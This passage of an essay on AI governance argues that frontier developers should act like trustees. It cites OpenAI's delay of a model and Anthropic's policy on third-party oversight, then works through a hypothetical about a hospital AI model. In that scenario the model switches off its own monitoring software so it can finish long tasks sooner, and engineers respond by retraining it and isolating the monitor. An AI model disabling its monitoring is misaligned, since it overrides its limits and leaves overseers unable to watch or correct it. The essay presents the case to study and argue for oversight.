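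No court gives directions to frontier AI developers as courts do to trustees. The nearest equivalent is a government, and in August OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. An official described this to Axios as voluntary. OpenAI was reporting its decision, not asking the government to make one, as a trustee seeking directions would ask a court. The administration was working at the time on a process for evaluating models before release, but companies didn't yet know how long a review would take or who would see their models.

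Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. These third parties could apply the same rule to competitors, which would largely remove the objection about rivals. This arrangement would also answer the complaint that companies have no right to decide for humanity. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to push harder for regulation than it has.

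Until such a body exists, a developer can act as a trustee would. It can keep the model off the market while it asks officials for direction, give them the unfavourable evidence along with the rest, and publish the date by which it needs an answer.

### The three runs, continued

Suppose the managers accept a duty to protect. They tell the hospital about the three runs straight away, and give the decision about the launch date to people whose pay doesn't depend on it. Engineers run another 10,000 tasks and see 38 failures, about 1 in 260. The logs show that the monitoring software was slowing the model down on long jobs, and that the model switched it off to finish sooner.

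The engineers retrain the model and move the monitoring to a machine it can't reach. In 10,000 new runs it never tries to interfere. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, which at 200 tasks a day would mean an attempt roughly every 17 days. Any attempt should now fail, but the hospital keeps its own log anyway, because doing so takes little effort. The developer gives the regulator the results of all 21,000 runs and launches four weeks late. Meanwhile, another hospital buys a rival's model after asking the rival to run the same test.

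The ordinary duty of care requires most of this. A careful company would have looked for the cause, repaired it and tested again, even if it did not consider itself anyone's trustee. The duty of loyalty adds the rule about who set the launch date.

The case is harder if the engineers find 38 failures but no cause. The developer could then sell the model only to customers who keep separate logs, or hold off selling to hospitals until it understood the fault. If the model could also hack into other companies' systems, separate logs wouldn't be enough. The developer should then stop using it even internally, except in isolated tests, and ask the government before doing anything more.
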